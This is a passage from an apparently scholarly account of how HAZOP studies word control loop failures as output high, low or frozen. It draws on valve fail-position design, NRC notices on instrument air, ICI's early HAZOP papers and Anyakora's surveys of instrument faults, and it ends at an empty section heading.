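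A HAZOP team that assumes a frozen valve stays at its normal opening will therefore underestimate the consequence. That assumption is also wrong if Isaac was right about when failures tend to happen, though Isaac gave no figures. Locking the valve in place may still be better than letting a spring move it when fully open and fully closed are both dangerous.

### Losing air in different places

Many valves have a positioner, a small controller that compares the stem's position with the main controller's signal and adds or releases air until they match. The positioner has its own air supply, so a valve can lose either its signal or its air without losing the other.

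Siemens' *SIPART PS2 Valve Positioner Fail Safe Positions* (2013) shows that losing air and losing the signal can have different effects. The positioner for single-acting actuators, which usually have a spring, releases the air in both cases. If the signal fails, the positioner for double-acting actuators sends full pressure to one side of the piston and vents the other, which drives the valve to one end. If the supply air fails, it traps the air on both sides and the valve stays put, unless it is fitted with an optional Siemens part that vents one side.

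The table applies this to a heater's fuel valve with each type of actuator. The heater has an ordinary direct-acting pneumatic transmitter.

| What is missing | Valve with a closing spring | Valve with a double-acting piston |
|---|---|---|
| Air at the transmitter only | Opens, because the heater appears cold | Opens, for the same reason |
| Signal at the positioner | Closes | Goes to the end that the piping determines |
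| Air at the positioner | Closes | Stays put, but may drift |
| Air across the whole site | Closes in the end | Stays put, but not necessarily where it was before the fault |

The last row depends on the order in which instruments lose their air. If the transmitter's air pressure falls first, the controller may open the fuel valve before the positioner is affected. A spring-return valve later closes, but a piston valve's positioner may trap the air and hold the valve wide open. The drawing could correctly mark the piston valve "fail last" even though it moved a long way during the failure.

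Siemens explains that its fieldbus positioners, which use a digital link, can also lose communication while they still have power. The user can set the Profibus version to hold the last setpoint, move to a preset position or move to the position it takes in a power failure, and can set how long it waits before acting. A preset position can be anywhere between open and closed, so it may not fit "high", "low" or "frozen".

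### Air that fails slowly or is dirty

A site-wide loss of air affects many valves at once and may be gradual. NRC's *Information Notice No. 82-25* (1982) describes tests at the Grand Gulf nuclear plant in Mississippi, where the operating company slowly lowered the instrument air pressure. Many isolation valves, which are meant to be either fully open or fully shut, did not reach their fail-safe positions. In another test, the pressure fell from 110 psi to atmospheric in one minute, and 48 valves failed.

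These actuators relied on a tank of stored air, which selector valves were supposed to send to the actuator when the supply failed. When the pressure fell slowly, the selector valves stuck partway at about 20 psi and vented the stored air. The actuators worked only if the pressure fell quickly. The specification required the valves to go to a set position on loss of air but did not state how fast the pressure would fall. The company decided to add pressure switches that would trigger each valve before its selector valve began to move.

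A spring needs no stored air, but it can move the valve only if the air in the actuator escapes. At the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin, some isolation valves designed to fail closed did not close when the solenoid valves that release air from their actuators lost electric power, according to a 1988 NRC notice.

Valves can also fail when air is present but dirty. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-28* (1987) reports 29 failures of safety-related systems caused by degraded or faulty air systems. These failures disprove the assumption in accident analyses that equipment would either fail safe without air or keep working on a backup supply. At the Brunswick 2 reactor in 1985, contaminants in the air prevented several main steam isolation valves from closing. The notice does not give the number of valves in service or how often they worked, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from it.

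A major concern in NRC training material is that one cause could disable valves in several redundant systems at the same time. On a process plant, too, the effects of a site-wide failure depend on the combination of fail positions. The separator overfills if only its outlet valve fails closed, but not if its inlet valve fails closed as well. A team that considers loss of air to one valve at a time could miss this difference.

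### Designed, commanded and jammed positions

Three different things can determine where a valve ends up:

| | Designed position | Commanded position | Jammed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The valve loses air or signal | A faulty controller or false measurement moves a working valve | The valve cannot respond |
| Who or what determines it | The designer | The controller's output | Where the valve was when it jammed |
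| Separator outlet valve | Closed | Open, closed or in between | Anywhere |
| What the controller's output shows | Possibly an ordinary value | The valve's actual position | Possibly a very different position |
| What an operator can do | Restore the air or use a handwheel | Switch the controller to manual, if manual control still works | Use a bypass or another valve |

The drawing shows only the position the designers chose for a valve when air or signal is lost. The FC (fail closed) mark on the separator's outlet valve therefore does not rule out the worksheet row in which the valve opens, because a controller stuck at full output will hold it open against its spring for as long as the air lasts. A fail-open valve can also stay shut, as in AIChE's bulletin, where a cooling valve did so after a linkage broke. The bulletin advises hazard reviews to consider valves that do not move or that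 end up somewhere other than their designed position.

The HAZOP entries have to cover all three columns. "High" and "low" can describe a valve's designed failure position as well as a commanded one, and "frozen" can mean a deliberate lock, a jammed valve or a controller whose output has stopped changing. These causes need different safeguards. Comparing the controller's output with a separate position transmitter on the valve will reveal a jammed valve as soon as the controller tries to move it, but will not reveal a controller fault, because the two readings will still agree.

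LANL's guide explicitly excludes both valves that keep their last position and faults inside instruments, so a loop can meet its guidance and still have a dangerous "high" or "frozen" entry in a HAZOP. The guide does warn that some digital controllers fail unpredictably, and that some combinations of restart settings can cause unexpected and unsafe operation when power returns.

### What design documents can show about the HAZOP entries

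Isaac's paper shows that in 1960, before ICI developed HAZOP, engineers already distinguished between valves that open, close or stay put on failure. The symposium was about process hazards, so at least part of the field that produced HAZOP knew the distinction. It is still standard. Emerson defines a fail-safe valve as one that opens fully, closes fully or stays in its last position, and asks customers to specify which when they order.

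This does not prove that HAZOP teams took "high, low or frozen" from valve design. A controller's output can also end at either limit or stay put, so designers and HAZOP teams could have arrived at the same list independently. They also use it differently, since a designer chooses one fail position for each valve, whereas a HAZOP team considers several possible failures of the same loop. If teams had simply copied the marks from their drawings, the separator's outlet valve would have an entry for failing closed and none for failing open. The entry for an open valve must come from considering faulty controllers, false measurements or jammed valves. Design documents that cover only lost air do not show when teams began considering those failures.

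## What HAZOP papers, guides and standards say about control loop failure

Several years before ICI began HAZOP, Isaac listed seven reasons a process variable can move far from its setpoint while an automatic controller is controlling it. A HAZOP team considers many of the same reasons when it reviews a control loop. Some entries in the last column of the table are inferences from how the loops work.

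| Reason | Example | What the valve does |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive demand | The plant has to deliver more than its equipment can | Opens fully |
| Failure of the controlled flow | Cooling water stops | Opens fully, to no effect |
| Transient disturbance | Demand changes faster than the plant can respond | Moves the right way but too late |
| Mechanical failure of plant | A gas-fired heater's coil bursts | Opens fully |
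| Saturation or instability | A batch reactor starts up under temperature control | Goes to a limit, or keeps moving back and forth |
| Failure of instrument power | The air supply fails | Goes where its spring takes it, or stays put if it has a lock |
| Mechanical failure of instruments | A thermocouple burns through | Closes, if the instrument has burnout protection |

Isaac used "saturation" to mean that a measurement reaches the end of its range or that the valve "travels to one of its limits". In the batch reactor, the temperature stays below the setpoint for a long time during heating, so integral action drives the output to its limit. The controller starts to reduce the heat only after the temperature passes the setpoint, so the reactor overshoots. Isaac recommended a cut-out that suspends integral action during start-up.

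Nothing is broken in that reactor, and in three other rows the valve opens fully although every instrument works. A fully open valve was therefore common when a plant was in trouble, whatever the cause. A valve stays put only once, because a designer has added a lock. The list also includes instability, which "high, low or frozen" leaves out.

The words "high" and "low" may come from alarm panels. Isaac describes some panels with a pair of lamps for "high-low" and others with three for "high-normal-low". Operators and engineers were therefore already using both words for measurements in 1960, and could easily have extended them to controllers.

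### ICI's first studies

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, dated HAZOP's origin to 1963. Crawley dates it to 1964, when ICI's Heavy Organic Chemicals Division applied method study to the design of a phenol plant. Method study came from factory work, where analysts broke a job into steps and questioned each one. Lihou's *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time* also traces HAZOP to method study and cites a 1968 paper by Elliott and Owen of ICI's Mond Division, who asked what, how, when and where, and used "why" to prompt further thought.

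ICI had practical reasons to question its designs. According to Crawley, one of its new paraxylene plants took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned a vinyl acetate plant within six months of start-up. In 1968, ICI tried the fully developed method on the boilers of an olefins plant.

The division specialised in large continuous plants and focused on their steady state. This may have affected what teams wrote about valves, because a frozen valve causes no deviation until the load changes. Crawley reports that offshore operators, who took up HAZOP in the late 1970s, also studied mostly the steady state at first.

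The method spread to other companies through articles by Lawley of ICI and a guide that the Chemical Industries Association published in 1977. Lihou notes that the guide drew on a report by Knowlton and Shipley of ICI's Pharmaceuticals Division. The name "HAZOP" was not yet settled at about that time. The contents page of ICI's *Safety Newsletter No. 96*, probably from early 1977, lists an item on how an "operability study (or Hazop)" differs from a hazard analysis.

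### Lawley's example

Later writers reused a worked example from Lawley's 1974 article. *Methodologies for hazard analysis and risk assessment* (Hope, Bjordal and colleagues, 1982) reproduced part of it for Concawe, an association of European oil companies. In the example, a pump sends a light hydrocarbon from a storage tank to a second tank about 800 metres away, where water settles out before the hydrocarbon goes to a reactor. The team applies the guide word "none" to the flow between the tanks.

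The causes include a lack of feed in the storage tank and a failed pump. Another row combines a blocked line, an isolation valve closed by mistake and a control valve that "fails shut". In all three cases, the reactor loses its feed and the pump overheats because it is pumping against a closed line. The team calls for a return line on each pump to keep some liquid flowing, and a check of the pump strainer design.

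The three causes have little in common mechanically: a clogged strainer, a person turning the wrong handle, and a controller losing its signal. They share a row because they have the same effect on the flow and call for the same actions. "Fails shut" is enough detail to choose those actions, since the return line protects the pump whatever closed the valve.

Recording a control loop failure only as output high, low or frozen is not always enough to judge an alarm. The team asks for a low-level alarm on the settling tank's level controller. If that controller moves the inlet valve and its transmitter sticks at a high reading, the controller closes the valve and the tank empties, but the alarm does not sound because it receives the same high reading. If the valve has failed instead, the alarm works.

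Hope and colleagues describe their table as a modified example, so "fails shut" may not be Lawley's exact wording. They also reproduce only the "no flow" rows, so it is unclear whether Lawley listed the valve failing open under "more flow". The wording of the 1977 guide is also uncertain, because the histories by Lihou and Crawley do not quote the causes it lists.

Crawley's 2018 paper does contain the matching pair, in an appendix that lists causes for a HAZOP of an oil-drilling operation. "Valve closure" appears under no flow and "valves open fully" under more flow. Crawley also suggests that facilitators replace a bare "no flow" with questions such as what would happen if a particular control valve closed. Neither the list nor the questions mention a valve that sticks partway.

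### Why a frozen valve is easy to leave out

Hope and colleagues list the guide words "none", "more of", "less of", "part of", "more than" and "other". A valve that fails shut is an obvious cause of "none", and one that fails open is an obvious cause of "more of". No guide word leads directly to a frozen valve, which causes no deviation on its own.

Teams' choices about what to record made an omission more likely. In Lawley's example, the team recorded only realistic problems that it had agreed someone should act on. Hope and colleagues add that HAZOP is generally not concerned with severe but improbable events, or with combinations of them. That is a weak reason to ignore a frozen valve, since changes in inflow are common on most plants. But a team working quickly could treat the frozen valve and a change in inflow as two separate problems and record neither.

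Crawley's estimate of how often HAZOPs miss something gives a more hopeful view. Many problems come up under at least two guide words. If a team has a chance F of missing a problem each time, it misses the problem both times with probability

F × F = F²

A frozen valve can cause both a high and a low level, so the team has two chances to notice it. If the probability of missing it is 20 per cent each time, the team misses it both times only 4 per cent of the time, provided the two misses are independent. But a team that misses the frozen valve once because it thinks of control valves only as open or shut will probably miss it again, so the overall probability of missing it stays close to 20 per cent.

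Later analysis may also have encouraged teams to name a definite end state. When a HAZOP reveals a serious problem, an analyst may draw a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could lead to an accident. Hope and colleagues explain that fault trees suit either-or conditions such as "valve open or closed" but do not easily represent rates, partial failures or changes over time.

For the separator, an analyst can enter "outlet valve fails open" as a single event with a single frequency. A frozen valve takes more work:

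frequency of accident = frequency of freezing × probability that the inflow changes enough before someone notices

Suppose the valve freezes once in 10 years, and a freeze has a 0.3 probability of causing the accident if the other safeguards fail. If those safeguards always failed, the accident would happen about once in 33 years. The probability that a freeze causes the accident depends on how steady the inflow is and how often operators check the valve, and a HAZOP worksheet usually includes neither.

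### ICI's newsletter on control faults

Control loops take up many rows of a HAZOP worksheet partly because they cause many deviations. ICI's *Some Instruments Which Cannot Do What We Want Them to Do*, a safety newsletter from January 1979, describes a plant that overheated soon after start-up until its flanged joints were fuming. Someone had unplugged an instrument that served as both the temperature controller and the high-temperature trip. ICI advised keeping trips and controllers separate, because the most common cause of a high temperature, pressure or level is a fault in the system that controls it.

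ICI gave no figures for this claim. Isaac, who worked for an instrument company, had written in 1960 that instruments generally fail mechanically only in exceptional conditions, such as severe corrosion. Both statements can be true, because an unplugged controller is a fault in the control system but not a mechanical failure.

The same newsletter shows that a HAZOP team could consider how equipment failed, as well as its final state, when a safeguard depended on the cause. Another company had ordered a boiler with a trip to shut off the fuel if the air supply failed. The trip measured the voltage at the fan's motor. An operability study found that it would work if the motor lost power, but not if the fan's belt broke, its impeller came loose or a plastic sheet covered its inlet, even though the deviation is "no air flow" in every case. ICI advised measuring the air flow directly.

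The newsletter also describes a valve that did not move. An ethylene oxide plant had shut down, and a light on the control panel indicated that the oxygen valve had closed. But the light showed only that a small solenoid valve had lost power, which should have released the air holding the oxygen valve open. A wasps' nest had blocked the vent, so the oxygen kept flowing and the plant blew up. ICI listed four ways this kind of valve could stay open, including "The trip valve fails to move". By 1979, then, ICI's safety staff were writing about valves that stayed where they were, though this was a shutdown valve in an accident report and not a control valve in a HAZOP.

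ICI also described an explosion at a nitric acid plant in which a problem with one control loop caused an error in another. The plant vaporised ammonia and mixed it with air, and a ratio controller was meant to keep the proportion of ammonia below the explosive level. The vaporiser's level controller was out of order, so operators were controlling the level by hand. The level rose too high, and ammonia droplets left with the vapour. The flowmeter did not measure the droplets properly, so the ratio controller let too much ammonia through.

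The size of the error follows from how a common type of flowmeter works. The meter measures the pressure drop across a restriction and assumes a certain density. If the actual density is different,

true flow / indicated flow = √(true density / assumed density)

If droplets raise the density by 50 per cent, the true flow is √1.5, or 1.22, times the reading. ICI estimated that the flow could be 25 per cent higher than the reading, depending on the design of the meter.

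A worksheet could record the start of this accident as "level controller fails, high level". The ratio controller would not need its own row, because it had not failed. The team would have foreseen the explosion only by tracing the droplets into the next section of the plant and asking how they would affect the flowmeter there.

### "Sticking" in 1990

By 1990, according to Lihou, HAZOP practice could be very different from Lawley's papers and the 1977 guide. Study leaders had adapted the method for offshore platforms, water treatment and other industries. From eight studies, Lihou listed common ways in which plants lose containment, including gas breaking through from a high-pressure separator "due to sticking of the level control valve". The remedy was either to make the downstream vessel strong enough for the upstream pressure or to install a highly reliable protective system.

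This is the same accident as in the first row of the separator's worksheet, but Lihou attributes it to a valve that sticks rather than one that opens. To let gas through, the valve must have stuck at an opening too large for the incoming liquid. "Sticking" is the fault, and "fails open" is the position the valve ends up in. The remedy is the same for both, so a team would have little reason to give them separate rows.

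Lihou also applied a severity scale to each consequence. A consequence of severity S should happen less than once in 10^S years, so one of severity 4 should happen less than once in 10,000 years. To use such a scale, a team has to decide how bad each entry could become. For a valve stuck at an unknown position, the cautious choice is to assume that it is fully open, and the entry then looks the same as "fails open".

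Lihou's guide words for step-by-step operations, such as unloading a tanker, include "early", "late" and "repeat". These words describe timing, which is the main difference between a frozen valve and one driven to a limit. Lihou did not extend them to control loops.

### Feltoe's list of failures

Feltoe (2008), in *Adding Failure Effects to HAZOP*, proposed that teams start each section of plant by working through a list of equipment and control failures, then apply the traditional guide words and record only what is new. Feltoe had used the method in about 100 studies and argued that it spares a tired team from repeatedly thinking up causes for "high flow". Feltoe acknowledged that a ready-made list can discourage original thinking, but doubted that much original thinking survives the first few days of a long study. The evidence is Feltoe's experience and feedback from clients, with no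 comparison of studies done with and without the list.

The contents of the list matter more under this method because the team starts from it. Feltoe's example is a distillation column that separates butane from heavier liquid. Each controller appears twice, as "Fails Hi" and "Fails Lo". The valve movements below follow from the deviations Feltoe recorded.

| Entry | Deviation | What the valve must have done |
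|---|---|---|
| Feed flow controller fails high | Low flow | Closed |
| Feed flow controller fails low | High flow | Opened |
| Level controller fails high | Low level | Opened |
| Level controller fails low | High level | Closed |
| Temperature controller fails high | Low temperature | Closed, cutting the hot oil |

"High" here refers to the reading. When a flow loop "fails high", the controller receives a false high reading and closes the valve to reduce the flow. On the level loop, a false high reading makes the controller open the outlet valve. A reader who took "fails high" to mean a high controller output would get the level loop right but the flow and temperature loops wrong.

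Feltoe also uses "fails high" in a milder sense than the term suggests. The transmitter reads a fixed amount above the true level, and the controller keeps working. Suppose the separator's transmitter reads 0.2 metres too high. The controller opens the valve further until the reading returns to the setpoint, which leaves the true level 0.2 metres below the setpoint. The valve then returns to about half open, because it still has to pass 40 m³ an hour. The liquid remains 0.3 metres above the outlet, and no gas escapes.

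In this case the loop still responds to changes in the inflow, so its final output isn't frozen, and it is neither high nor low. Only an error of more than half a metre would expose the outlet. The reading could then never fall to the setpoint, so integral action would drive the valve fully open. "Level transmitter fails high" can therefore mean a slightly low level or a burst vessel downstream, depending on the size of the error.

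Feltoe left out separate entries for control valves, arguing that transmitter failures already cover them and are worse because the operator doesn't know anything is wrong. The argument is good for detection, since a jammed valve leaves the level display and its alarms working, but weaker for consequences, since a loop with a small transmitter error can still respond to a slug of liquid and a loop with a jammed valve cannot. Feltoe did use "stuck in wrong position" for block valves, which are meant to be either open or closed, so the omission of stuck control valves was deliberate.

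Feltoe also explained why the list contains effects and not the faults behind them. A team can consider any credible failure and, if it is likely enough and its consequences are serious, ask someone to analyse the detailed failure modes after the meeting. This division of labour is reasonable if the short entry is accurate enough to show that more analysis is needed.

### The later guides

The main British guidance after 1977 was *HAZOP: Guide to Best Practice*, which Crawley wrote with colleagues. Crawley's history of its three editions shows when they took up some of the gaps in the early method. The first edition, in 2000, encouraged teams to tabulate meaningful combinations of guide words and process variables before the meeting. The second, in 2008, added a chapter on computer-controlled plants. The third, in 2015, gave more attention to how a process changes over time and to "safe holding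 positions", the states in which part of a plant can wait after an upset.

A safe holding position applies to a whole section of plant, unlike a valve's fail position, and may require some valves to close, some to open and others to keep controlling. In 2018, half a century after the first trial, Crawley still thought the dynamics of start-up and shutdown needed more attention.

IEC 61882, the international standard on HAZOP, also covers how to conduct a study. Such guidance influences how teams word control loop failures mainly through its examples, which they can copy into their worksheets.

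### Pressure-relief design as a second source

HAZOP teams could also have taken their wording from engineers who design pressure relief systems, many of whom follow API 521, an American Petroleum Institute standard. To size a relief valve, an engineer has to assume what every control valve nearby will do in an emergency.

*When a Control Valve Phase Change Results in Unfavorable Control Response*, a 2023 conference abstract, advises engineers not to rely on ordinary controls to help, and to assume that they will respond harmfully if they can. In its example, a vessel loses its liquid feed and gas blows through the level control valve into the next vessel. The level controller would normally close the valve as the level fell, but because that would help, the engineer ignores it and assumes that the valve stays where it was.

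The answer changes if the level controller sets the setpoint of a flow controller, which moves the valve. The valve may open further once gas reaches it, presumably because the flowmeter registers the gas as too little liquid. The engineer has to allow for this harmful response.

The two assumptions can lead to very different relief valve sizes. The separator's outlet valve is normally half open. If gas flow is roughly proportional to the opening, the valve passes about twice as much gas fully open as it does half open. A relief valve sized for an outlet valve that stays half open would then have only about half the capacity needed for one that opens fully.

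Under this practice, a valve may open, close or stay put, which matches the three HAZOP entries better than any of the HAZOP examples above. The practice also makes no allowance for a convenient fail position, such as that of the separator's outlet valve. However, "stationary" here means that the engineer does not assume the valve will help, not that the valve has jammed.

Relief calculations and HAZOP worksheets are directly connected in at least one case. In Feltoe's worksheet, the safeguard against a level controller that "fails high" is a vent large enough for a level valve that has failed open. A team that checks this safeguard has to use the relief engineer's assumption about the valve, so the wording could have passed from relief calculations to worksheets in this way by 2008. An abstract from 2023 is not evidence of what API 521 contained in the 1960s or of whether the first ICI teams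 used it.

### What the wording suggests about its origin

In date order, the documents do not show a steady move from valves to controller outputs, or from two states to three.

| Date | Source | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Isaac | "travels to one of its limits"; "stay-put" | Control valve |
| 1979 | ICI | "fails to move" | Shutdown valve |
| 1982, after Lawley (1974) | Hope and colleagues | "fails shut" | Control valve |
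| 1990 | Lihou | "sticking" | Control valve |
| 2008 | Feltoe | "Fails Hi", "Fails Lo" | Reading |
| 2018 | Crawley | "valve closure", "valves open fully" | Valve |

None of these HAZOP examples lists all three states for the same loop, and none uses "high" or "low" for the controller's output. The closest match to those terms is in Emerson's troubleshooting chart for technicians, which describes controllers that remain at full or zero output. "High, low or frozen" is therefore best understood as a summary of several ways of writing about loops, and "frozen" has the least support in published HAZOP examples.

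Either the limits of pneumatic and analogue hardware or the HAZOP worksheet could explain "high" and "low". A team that has to find causes for "more flow" and "no flow" will think of valves opening and closing, whatever kind of controller moves them. If the hardware were the main reason, the wording should have changed as computers replaced pneumatic controllers. Feltoe and Crawley were still using the same pairs decades later, which suggests that the worksheet or habit had at least as much influence. This evidence is not conclusive, because a valve on a computer-controlled plant still moves only between fully open and fully closed.

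The original texts of Lawley's article and the 1977 guide are the most likely places to find an earlier example with all three states. Such an example would show that HAZOP teams used the full list while most of their plants still had simple controllers, but not whether they took the list from the instruments, from relief calculations or from the guide words.

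## Surveys of instrument failures on working plants

Maintenance records provide a check on HAZOP worksheets because they describe failures that have happened, not ones a team has imagined. Instrument fitters write job sheets without guide words, so they may describe a failure that a worksheet would leave out.

The most useful records date from the years when ICI was first trying out HAZOP. Anyakora (1971) collected fault reports from three works between 1968 and 1970 for a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University of Technology, *Malfunction of Process Instruments and Its Detection Using a Process Control Computer*. The thesis studied how a computer could recognise a faulty instrument, and Anyakora needed the survey to learn what real faults looked like.

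### Three works and 4,500 instrument-years

| Works | What it made | Instruments | Length of survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heavy organic chemicals | 7,998 | 0.48 years |
| B | Heavy inorganic chemicals | 951 | 0.40 years |
| C | Glass | 443 | 0.86 years in one plant, 0.46 in the other |

The total of 9,392 instruments, which Anyakora rounds to about 9,500, gave roughly 4,500 instrument-years of operation. Works A, which used mostly pneumatic instruments, dominates the results. Works B used electronic instruments and Works C used both kinds.

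Instrument records showed how many of each type were in service, and job sheets showed how many faults occurred. The failure rate is

faults per year = number of faults / (number of instruments × years of survey)

Controllers, for example, had 164 faults in 575 instrument-years, or 0.29 faults per controller per year, which is about one every three and a half years.

A failure meant that an instrument was "not working to the process operator's satisfaction". Anyakora considered this broad definition the only practical one. The published rates include both definite failures and "incidents", such as a calibration error of less than 2 per cent of full scale or a check in which the fitter found nothing wrong. At Works A, 77 per cent of the faults were definite failures and 23 per cent were incidents.

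### Faults in one flow loop

Adding the failure rates of a loop's parts gives a rough rate for the whole loop. In a common flow loop, two narrow tubes called impulse lines connect the pipe to a differential-pressure transmitter. Anyakora counted the two tubes as one item.

| Part | Number in survey | Faults | Faults per year | Share of loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | 636 | 559 | 1.73 | 51% |
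| Impulse lines | 1,099 | 416 | 0.77 | 23% |
| Control valve | 1,531 | 447 | 0.60 | 18% |
| Controller | 1,192 | 164 | 0.29 | 9% |
| Whole loop | | | 3.39 | |

An average loop would therefore have a fault about every three and a half months. Nearly three-quarters of the faults would be in the measurement, and under a tenth in the controller. The separator's level loop would be much the same, because differential-pressure transmitters measuring level had 1.71 faults a year.

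Loss of air supply accounted for about 4 per cent of a pneumatic loop's failures. The supply to a single instrument failed 0.048 times a year. A loop has three supplies, for the transmitter, controller and valve, so together they failed 0.14 times a year. Connections failed even less often, at 0.03 times a year for electrical ones and 0.013 for pneumatic ones.

Among the design guides, Isaac and LANL concentrated on lost signals, and *Valve Failure Modes* treated broken wires and loose connections as the most likely faults. But at these three works, the fail position on a drawing would have determined what the valve did in only a small minority of faults. The rates understate the importance of lost air, though, because a site-wide air failure affects every valve at once.

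Blocked impulse lines were much more common. Of 364 impulse line faults at Works A, 194 were blockages and 99 were leaks. If the same proportion applied at all three works, blockages alone would cause about 0.41 faults a year in each flow loop, more than the controller would.

The main influence on the failure rate was the process fluid. At Works A, instruments in contact with process fluids had 1.15 faults a year on average, against 0.31 for those that were not. Anyakora also compared instruments on clean and dirty fluids:

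| | Clean fluids | Dirty fluids |
|---|---|---|
| Control valve | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Differential-pressure transmitter | 0.39 | 1.91 |
| Controller, which touches neither | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Total without impulse lines | 0.82 | 3.06 |

The controller accounts for nearly a third of the clean total but under a tenth of the dirty one. The clean figure for transmitters is uncertain because it is based on five faults in 27 instruments.

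Anyakora could not separate pneumatic from electronic instruments but thought any difference was small compared with the effect of the fluid. A computer replaces only the controller. The impulse lines, transmitters and valves, which caused over nine-tenths of the faults in this loop, remained in contact with the same fluids. The fact that HAZOP texts kept "high" and "low" after computers arrived is therefore weaker evidence that these terms depend little on the hardware.

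### Hard-over signals

At Works A, the job sheets included operators' comments, which Anyakora used to try to reconstruct what each signal had done. Anyakora concluded that most of the failures were "hard-over", meaning that the signal went to zero or full scale. This is the closest field evidence for the HAZOP categories "high" and "low", but no count supports it.

The finding is also mainly about measurements, and a low flow reading usually produces a high controller output. A count of hard-over measurements would support the idea that loops end at a limit, but it would not show which limit the valve reached.

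Operators are also more likely to notice a recorder pen at the end of its chart than a reading that has stuck at a normal value, so the survey probably undercounts frozen instruments, especially on plants that ran steadily.

Doria and Jones, in *Instrument Reliability*, a conference paper on maintenance, state instead that most instrument failures develop slowly. Both claims can be true if a transmitter drifts for weeks before its signal reaches a limit and an operator reports it. They also warn that an instrument that appears to work but measures wrongly can have worse consequences than one that has obviously failed. A survey based on operators' complaints is least likely to include such instruments.

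For a computer, a hard-over signal is easy to detect. If L and U are the lower and upper ends of the scale and d is a small margin, the computer raises an alarm when the reading x satisfies

x < L + d or x > U − d

Anyakora noted that this test gives false alarms and that a hard-over signal often means the instrument has already failed completely. Detecting a frozen signal requires a different test, such as checking whether the reading fluctuates too little.

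Anyakora tested this idea in the laboratory on a differential-pressure transmitter, with its impulse lines either working normally or frozen, and measured the total power of the signal's fluctuations in three runs of each kind. The normal runs gave 734, 1,372 and 9,029, and the frozen ones gave 167, 209 and 242. The difference was clear, but the quietest normal run had only about three times the power of the noisiest frozen one. A very steady flow could therefore trigger an alarm that uses a fixed limit to detect frozen lines.

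### Valves that stick

The closest evidence for valves failing "frozen" comes from a preliminary survey that Anyakora was not free to publish in full. About half of the valve failures in it involved a sticking stem or a blocked body. The main survey cannot be used to confirm this, because Anyakora classified 23 of the 359 control valve faults at Works A as blockages and 53 as leaks but gave no count for sticking.

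Anyakora explains that most of the friction in a sticking valve comes from the packing around the stem. The friction gets worse when the valve has been still for some time and process material has thickened in the packing. The valve may then ignore small changes in the controller's output, or it may stick and jump repeatedly, which makes the process oscillate. Ignoring small changes resembles the HAZOP entry "frozen", but no entry covers repeated sticking and jumping.

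Some valves moved normally over only part of their range. Anyakora obtained data from a computer-controlled ammonia-soda plant at Winnington, where several valves were sluggish in 1967. When the computer signalled a valve to close, many of the faulty ones stayed between 5 and 37 per cent open. Anyakora pointed out that the fault might have gone unnoticed if the valves had been working at around half open.

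The separator shows why this matters. Suppose its outlet valve cannot close below 37 per cent. Fully open, it passes 80 m³ an hour, so at 37 per cent it passes 29.6 m³. The loop works normally at the usual inflow of 40 m³ an hour. If the inflow drops to 20 m³, the controller's output falls to zero, but the level keeps falling at

(29.6 − 20) / 4 = 2.4 metres an hour

and gas reaches the outlet after about 12 minutes. The output is low, the valve is partly open, and it would still respond if the controller asked it to open further. None of the three entries describes all of this.

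Anyakora expected that comparing the position commanded by the computer with the actual position from a position transmitter would be enough to reveal a jammed valve. In the Winnington data, however, the two also differed from time to time on the valves that had replaced the faulty ones by 1970. The spread of the differences over time was more informative and was generally much larger for the 1967 valves, but this was not a controlled test because the condition of the 1970 valves was unknown.

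### What operators wrote

Anyakora reproduced well over a hundred comments from the records. Some match the three HAZOP entries closely.

| Entry | Comments that fit |
|---|---|
| High | A transmitter with "continuous full output"; a boiler's steam flowmeter "reading full scale" |
| Low | "Air flow reading zero"; a valve that "remains shut" |
| Frozen | "Controller output not changing value"; "valve jammed" |
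| High or frozen | "Valve stuck open" |
| None of these | "Hunting"; "valve sluggish"; a thermocouple "reading walking all over"; a valve "passing when closed"; a valve that "seemed to have reversed its action" |

"Hunting" means the loop swings around its setpoint, and a valve that is "passing" leaks when shut. Another comment describes a level transmitter that read 16 inches higher than a direct measurement of the depth, which Feltoe would have called "fails high".

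The proportions in the table mean little because Anyakora printed only some of the comments and chose them partly to show how operators recognise a fault. The comments show that failures other than output high, low or frozen occurred, but not how common they were.

Several comments also show that it is hard to identify the failed part from what an operator sees. The unchanging controller output and the reversed valve both appear in a list of transmitter faults. A stuck transmitter could have kept a proportional controller's output constant, and a false flow reading could have made a working valve seem to move the wrong way.

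In another case, a controller was sending 20 psi, above the normal maximum of 15 psi, while the level in some caustic tanks was too high. The fitter found a two-inch nail and other pieces of metal blocking the valve. The controller had probably raised its output to open the valve fully and correct the high level. A HAZOP team that saw only the output record might have written "output high" as the cause, when it was a response to the blocked valve.

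### Later classifications

Anyakora, Engel and Lees published the survey's failure rates in *The Chemical Engineer* in 1971. The rates Doria and Jones quote from that article are almost the same as the thesis figures for differential-pressure transmitters and identical for analysers. Lees followed it in 1973 with a paper in the same journal on instrument failure modes. If anyone counted how many of these instruments failed high, low or stuck, the figures are most likely in that paper.

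A clear match for the three HAZOP entries appears in a later effort to pool failure data. Arner and Angstadt (2001), in *Where For Art Thou Failure Rate Data*, describe a database that chemical and oil companies were building through the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body. Its designers began with what an instrument loop is supposed to do and listed the ways it could fail. The list for the controller's output is:

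| Complete failures | Partial failures |
|---|---|
| Above 100 per cent | High |
| Frozen | Low |
| Below 0 per cent | Slow to respond |
| | Too fast |
| | Erratic |

The left-hand column lists "high, low or frozen" almost word for word and, unlike the HAZOP texts, applies the terms to the controller's output. A complete failure is the total loss of a function, while a partial failure leaves the function reduced or degraded. By these definitions, the three HAZOP entries are all complete failures, and most of the comments that do not fit them describe partial failures.

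In the database, "frozen" means that the final element has stopped responding to the measurement, whether the controller or the valve has failed. Like a HAZOP worksheet, this definition groups a jammed valve with a controller whose output has stopped changing. Arner and Angstadt give no failure rates, so their list shows which failures engineers thought worth counting, not which ones occurred most. The list also dates from long after HAZOP became established, so it cannot show where the first teams found their wording.

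Summers, in *Measuring the Reliability of Safety Controls, Alarms, and Interlocks*, gives similar examples for maintenance records: stuck in position, failed upscale, failed downscale and calibration drift. Summers advises technicians to describe what they find and let others decide whether the failure was dangerous, because a technician may see only the control system's response to the original fault.

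### Sensors, logic and actuators offshore

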